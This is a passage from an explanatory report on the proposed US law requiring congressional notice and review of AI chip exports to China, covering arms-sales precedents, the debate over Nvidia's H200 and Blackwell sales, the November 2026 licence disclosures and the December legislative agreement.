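| Fast track in the Senate | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Emergency waiver | Yes | No | No | No |
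| Public notice | Yes, unless classified | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Section 36 exempts small deals. In 1981 Congress set the thresholds for most buyers at $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other defence goods and services. The bill has no threshold, so BIS would have to prepare the full file even for a single server. Exporters would not be able to avoid review by splitting a big order into small ones, but the paperwork for minor sales could overwhelm the committees.

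Under the AECA, the president can skip the wait by declaring an emergency. The bill has no such waiver. Khawam thinks the omission is defensible because it is hard to imagine an emergency that would require sending AI chips to China, Russia or Iran.

Khawam also values notification because it brings decisions "into public view". The AECA, which the bill copies, requires the government to publish its unclassified notices. The bill sends its notices to two committees but doesn't require anyone to publish them, so journalists and voters might not hear about a chip sale unless a member of Congress told them.

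### Why Congress needs two-thirds

Congress originally had a much stronger power over arms sales. Under the 1976 law, it could block a sale with a concurrent resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber and does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*, a case about an immigration law that let either chamber overturn the executive's decision to let a person stay in the country. The Court ruled that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which requires a vote in both chambers and gives the president a chance to veto.

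The concurrent resolution for blocking arms sales did not go to the president for signature, so it had the same defect. Congress replaced it with a joint resolution in 1986. Since then, a president who wants to make a sale has needed the support of only one-third of one chamber plus one member to sustain a veto.

By Khawam's count, members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has blocked a sale. They came closest in 1986, when large majorities in both chambers voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. Ronald Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the two-thirds it needed. Congress still changed the sale, because Reagan had to drop the shoulder-fired Stinger missiles from the package to sustain his veto.

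Congress fared worse in 2019. Senator Robert Menendez had been holding up sales of precision bombs to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In May the administration declared an emergency over Iran and pushed through 22 arms deals, worth about $8 billion, without the usual review. None of the three attempts to override Trump's vetoes won more than 46 votes in the Senate. A president could not use an emergency declaration to bypass review under the chip bill, but the votes show how far Congress can be from the two-thirds needed to override a veto, even when majorities in both chambers object.

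### The informal hold

Congress has more influence than the count of failed resolutions suggests, because most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department shows a proposed sale to the committees in confidence, typically for 20 to 40 days, while staff ask for classified briefings and look into the buyer. A committee's chairman or most senior minority member can object by placing a hold. The department then "generally will not formally notify" the sale until the objection is resolved, according to a 2020 inspector general's report that Khawam quotes.

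Holds have no legal force. In February 2025 the administration overrode a hold by Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, and formally notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. Congress could then block the sales only by joint resolution. Senator Bernie Sanders forced votes that April on resolutions against arms sales to Israel, but only 15 senators supported them.

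Khawam's main criticism of the bill is that it copies the formal part of this system, which he regards as a backstop, and cannot copy the informal part. He doesn't think Congress should write holds into law, because they are valuable for being voluntary and confidential. A binding hold would also give a single member of Congress a veto, which would be hard to reconcile with *Chadha*. But without an early look at a complicated sale, the committees would have only 30 days to judge it. He doubts that an administration that opposes the bill's purpose would offer them more.

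The outlook for cooperation has improved a little since Khawam wrote in March 2026. BIS tightened access to advanced chips in November, and Banks now presents his version as putting Trump's policy into law. The Senate Banking Committee also has some leverage because it considers the president's nominee to run BIS. A senator who wanted earlier notice of chip sales could delay that nomination until BIS agreed. At least under the December and Senate texts, the committees would also start with more evidence than they usually get about a missile sale, because the certifications require the government to vouch for the buyer in much more detail than arms-sales notices do.

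### Does the bill invade the president's powers?

Some opponents call the bill an attack on presidential authority. Sacks replied "Correct" to a social media post that made this argument. The argument is based on the president's Article II power over foreign affairs. Trump has treated chip licences as something to bargain with when negotiating with foreign governments, and a law that delays some licences and forbids others would make those bargains harder to strike.

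Khawam answers that the power over exports originally belonged to Congress, and the president holds it mainly through laws such as ECRA. Congress can attach conditions to a power it delegates or take part of that power back. It has done so before. The AECA forbids weapons exports to state sponsors of terrorism, with a limited waiver, and in 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's stricter control after concerns about technology reaching China.

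Khawam also points out that no court has struck down the AECA's joint-resolution process. That is only modest evidence, because no resolution has ever blocked a sale, so no exporter has had a reason to sue over one. *Chadha* is better evidence, because the Court distinguished the veto it struck down from laws that make the executive report a decision and wait while Congress considers whether to legislate. It had accepted that kind of review in an earlier case. The Senate text uses the same kind of review, and the December text adds only a joint resolution that the president can veto. The objection is therefore much stronger on policy grounds than on constitutional ones.

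### Review or an outright ban

If Congress could only review Blackwell sales, opponents of a sale would need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a president who wanted to sell. Under the ban on restricted chips, the president would have to persuade Congress to change the law, or wait until BIS could raise the limits. This gives members who distrust the administration a reason to prefer the ban. Meeks and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove supported the bill after the committee added it, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026), from Kamlager-Dove's office.

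Khawam would rather extend review to the most powerful chips than ban their export, with informal holds and no emergency waiver. He argues that a ban reflects the threat as Congress sees it today and can remain in force after the reasons for it are gone, because Congress is slow to repeal laws. Review would also let an administration quietly withdraw a sale once it learned that Congress objected.

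The satellite law he cites as a precedent for the ban is also good evidence for this worry. American manufacturers complained for years that they were losing foreign customers because of the strict rules, but Congress didn't let the president loosen them until January 2013, more than 14 years after it passed the law. Even then it kept the restrictions on China. Chips change faster than satellites, so a limit set around the H200 could be badly outdated after 14 years.

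Still, Khawam's alternative relies on cooperation he doubts this administration would provide. Without it, review of Blackwell sales would depend on the certifications and a vote that Congress has never won. The Senate text instead deals with the rigidity by eventually letting BIS change the limits. The 18-month period in the defence-bill text may go further. If the ban expires after that period but the notice requirement does not, Blackwell sales would come under the same review as H200 sales from about mid-2028, which is close to what Khawam recommends.

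## The arguments over the bill and its path through Congress

Nearly everyone in this debate wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones in AI. Mast and his allies think chip sales to China weaken that lead. Their opponents think the sales protect it, and that the president should decide whether to allow them in any case.

### Mast's case

Mast treats advanced chips as military goods. When his House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill on 21 January 2026, he called them "the cutting edge of warfare". The committee lists nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons among the chips' uses. Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* quotes Mast asking why members wouldn't want to know "what the AI arms dealers want to sell to our adversaries".

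He also objects to the buyers, and says that Alibaba and Tencent spy on the United States. He calls them "Chinese military companies", a term from a Defense Department list. A company can be listed for contributing to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which commercial firms share technology with the armed forces, so a listing doesn't show that a particular shipment of chips would go to the army. Tencent has called its own listing a mistake.

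But Mast's argument requires only that American officials would be unable to tell whether Alibaba was putting the chips to military use. BIS can't inspect a data centre in Hangzhou without the Chinese government's permission, so it would have to take many of the buyer's promises on trust.

By the January session the bill had 15 cosponsors. Its outside supporters included FDD Action, the conservative think tank American Compass, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the American Security Fund, and Exiger, a company that sells supply-chain screening software. The committee called them "industry groups", but none was a chipmaker.

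### The case for selling

Sacks and Nvidia want Chinese developers to remain customers. Most AI developers write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and moving to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting much of that code. A Chinese company has little reason to do that if it can buy H200s. If it can't, it has to switch, and its orders give Huawei money and experience for designing better chips. Defenders of the sales add that the permitted chips aren't Nvidia's best.

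Exporters applied to send 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. At about $25,000 each, they would sell for $85 billion in total, part of which American companies could spend on research. But the sales would add that much revenue only if Nvidia could make the extra chips. As long as American and allied customers would buy everything it can produce, a sale to China mostly replaces a sale to someone else and adds little revenue.

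Critics also say the bill would restrict the president in negotiations. Trump met Xi in September 2026 while Senate Democrats pressed him over export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). A statutory ban on Blackwell sales would stop a president from offering better chips in talks like these, for example in return for rare-earth minerals. Supporters see this as an advantage because they fear such a trade. The ban might also help a president who didn't want to make the trade, since he could tell Xi that Congress had forbidden it.

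Chris McGuire criticises the policy as too permissive and would bar all AI chip sales to China. Even the later versions of the bill fall short of that standard, because they leave the H200 eligible for a licence.

### Do American chips replace Chinese ones?

Sacks's argument about Huawei assumes that a Chinese company buying an H200 would otherwise have bought a Chinese chip. That assumption fails if Chinese chipmakers already sell every chip they make, because imports then add to China's computing power without taking customers from them.

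The available figures better support the second description for now. Khawam's estimates imply that Chinese factories would make about 450,000 H200-equivalents in 2026, half of what the H200 rule would let in. The table compares this with the figures for requests, approvals and deliveries.

| | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Expected Chinese production in 2026 | about 450,000 H200-equivalents |
| Imports possible under the H200 rule's cap | nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents |
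| Exporters' requests, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million |
| BIS approvals in the same period | 879,868 |
| Beijing's approvals in January 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| Nvidia's deliveries, late July to late October 2026 | perhaps 80,000 to 100,000 |

The last figure is a rough estimate, made by dividing Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales for the quarter by an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 per chip. Some of those sales may have been of related products. The estimate is at least consistent with Reuters' reporting, in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

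Beijing was responsible for much of the gap between approvals and deliveries. In January it conditionally allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, according to a Reuters report relayed by Asianet Newsable (2026). But Chinese companies then backed away from their purchases on Beijing's instructions. Quartz (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Lutnick told senators in the spring that the Chinese government was blocking the purchases to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry". As of May, no H200s had arrived under the licences. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few".

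Lutnick's explanation casts some doubt on Sacks's theory that the sales would keep Chinese buyers dependent on American chips. China also received only a small part of what BIS had approved, which weakens the most alarming version of Mast's case. But Beijing's restrictions were the main barrier to the approved chips in the first half of 2026, and Beijing could have lifted them at any time.

Sacks's argument could become stronger once Chinese factories make enough chips to satisfy domestic demand, because an imported chip would then take a sale from Huawei. On present estimates, that is some years away.

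### The campaign against the bill and the committee vote

In the days before the January vote, conservative influencers attacked the bill on social media as a threat to Trump's authority. Some posts called it "pro China". Laura Loomer, an activist with a large following among Trump's supporters, opposed the bill, as did Sacks.

Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican on the committee, claimed that the influencers were acting "at the behest of foreign governments and corporate lobbyists". He named no government or company in the remarks Axios quotes, and the article doesn't identify anyone who paid for the posts. Nvidia had a motive and had lobbied Congress against the GAIN AI Act the year before, but neither fact shows that it paid influencers. Such payments would be hard to trace because US law requires companies to report what they spend on lobbying members of Congress directly, but generally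 not what they spend on urging the public to lobby them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation circulated a fact sheet to Republicans on the committee to counter the attacks. The group argued that the bill would advance Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies, and it cited Chinese admissions that China can't win the AI race without better chips.

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Two Republicans, Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky, voted no, and a third, Darrell Issa of California, voted present. The campaign against the bill had moved few votes, and no Democrat opposed it.

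Democrats had obtained the ban on Blackwell sales as part of a bipartisan agreement. Axios describes it as a two-year ban, which probably refers to the freeze on changing the chip limits. The committee also let the administration add countries to the list. Although the White House's own adviser opposed the bill, Mast said administration officials had given technical help with that change.

The vote didn't guarantee the bill time on the House floor. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, has a large say in what the House votes on, and he hadn't taken a position.

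### The Senate bill and the defence bill

Banks, a Trump ally, introduced the Senate version on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, usually one of the administration's harshest critics. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, which would handle the bill. Their partnership made it harder to dismiss the bill as an attack on the president, but the bill still needed time on the Senate floor.

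Congress reliably passes the annual defence bill, so it offered a way around that problem. Mast proposed his amendment to the House version in June, and Banks got his text into the Senate version in July. By October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions, the full House had passed its bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's.

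By then, two related bills accompanied the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad, so officials could detect smuggling. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines in China, chiefly those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

The MATCH Act addresses part of Sacks's objection. If China responds to a chip ban by expanding its own production, it will need more chipmaking machines, which the act would make harder to get. The three measures would therefore be stronger together than the chip bill alone. Negotiators later softened the servicing rules. American allies would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line, and ASML could still service restricted tools in China with US permission.

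The Chinese government denounced the package in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The complaint covered the machines that Chinese factories depend on as well as the chips, so it is not clear evidence that the government wanted the chips.

Such measures also had American opponents. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged Congress in November to leave them out of the defence bill. His article, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), argues that this would avoid harming the AI chip industry.

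### The licence records of November 2026

Two days after Tiahrt's article appeared, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, published BIS's records of chip licences for China. The records cover applications from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

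BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips the companies asked to send, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's list, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. McGuire called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

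Some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). McGuire's criticism is therefore fairest for Tencent, which has been on the list since January 2025 and received 17 percent of the approved chips. Its allocation was twice the 75,000-chip limit per company that Quartz had reported in May, though BIS may have applied that limit to each subsidiary separately.

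Mast was most critical of two companies named in Nvidia's applications, Maginfra and New Matrix, which he described as suspected "smuggling fronts". Reporters found that they had empty offices and links to companies under US sanctions. Tom's Hardware reported that both had been cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips, but Mast said only that it would be a serious concern "if BIS approved the sale". According to the committee, every application had rated the risk of diversion as "low".

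The Commerce Department replied that it had followed the H200 rule, which adds security requirements for applicants. A BIS spokesperson said that several agencies take part in these decisions and that Congress had received information on refusals as well as approvals. Nvidia said that the review had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes". Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, also thought BIS had been selective because it had approved only about one chip in four. Whether that rate was selective depends on how realistic the requests were. Exporters had asked for more than seven times China's expected production, so BIS could turn down most of the chips requested and still approve a very large number.

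### What advance notice would add

Mast's committee already had the right to see these files. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of ECRA, BIS must give licence information to a committee with jurisdiction if its chairman or senior minority member asks. Members may not publish confidential information unless the full committee decides that withholding it would be "contrary to the national interest". The committee decided on the release by a vote that day, although Mast presented it in his announcement as an exercise of his own authority.

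ECRA also requires the president to tell the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees in advance about changes to the export regulations. This requirement does not cover the individual licences that BIS grants under those regulations.

The bill would close that gap. BIS would have to send the committees each file before issuing a licence, so members wouldn't need to know what to ask for. It would also have to produce and explain the certifications. An applicant's "low" rating for the risk of diversion would no longer be enough, because officials themselves would have to vouch for the buyer.

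The waiting period may matter more than the information. According to the records, none of the approved chips had shipped by 11 May, which suggests that BIS compiled at least some of the files around then. If Mast received them soon afterwards, he knew about the approvals before most of the chips were delivered but had no way to delay the deliveries. The bill would have required BIS to wait at least 30 days before issuing each licence.

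The committee would still have to vote to publish the notices. The November release was possible because Republicans and Democrats on the committee were both unhappy with BIS. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the agency seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". A chairman closer to the administration could keep the notices private.

### The December agreement

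The records came out as Congress was turning against Nvidia over chip smuggling. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described many Republicans as open to tighter export controls. Scott, whose committee has jurisdiction over the Senate bill, had not yet endorsed the three measures.

Scott did so on 3 December, shortly before opening a hearing on export controls with Jensen Huang, who had resigned from Nvidia in November. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) shows how far Scott had moved towards Mast's position. In his opening statement, he said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut", and asked whether chip companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight".

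Huang acknowledged at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks then asked him about the GAIN AI Act. Faisal reports that Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight that bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment. The exchange suggests that Huang no longer opposed such legislation, though he no longer spoke for the company. Nvidia had announced that week that it would require some foreign cloud customers to install software that can track its chips for US government audits.

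Scott's approval settled the last known dispute among congressional leaders. The agreed package contains all three measures, including the ban on Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months, and Warren supports all of them. A Ronald Reagan Institute survey published the same day found that 57 percent of Americans favoured strict limits on sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, while 36 percent opposed them. It also found that 64 percent thought chip trade policy should prioritise preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24 percent preferred to let American firms sell their technology abroad. Banks cited the survey a few days later when he urged the Senate to pass the measures without delay, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

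The White House's position is less clear. The White House helped Nvidia defeat the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and Sacks opposed Mast's bill in January 2026. Sacks has since left his post, and the administration has tightened its own rules on remote access. Faisal's account of the December agreement mentions no White House objection.

Trump could still veto the defence bill, but that would be riskier than vetoing a resolution against a single chip sale. Many members who wouldn't defy a president over one export licence will do so to pass the defence bill. He vetoed the annual defence bill in December 2020 for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate.
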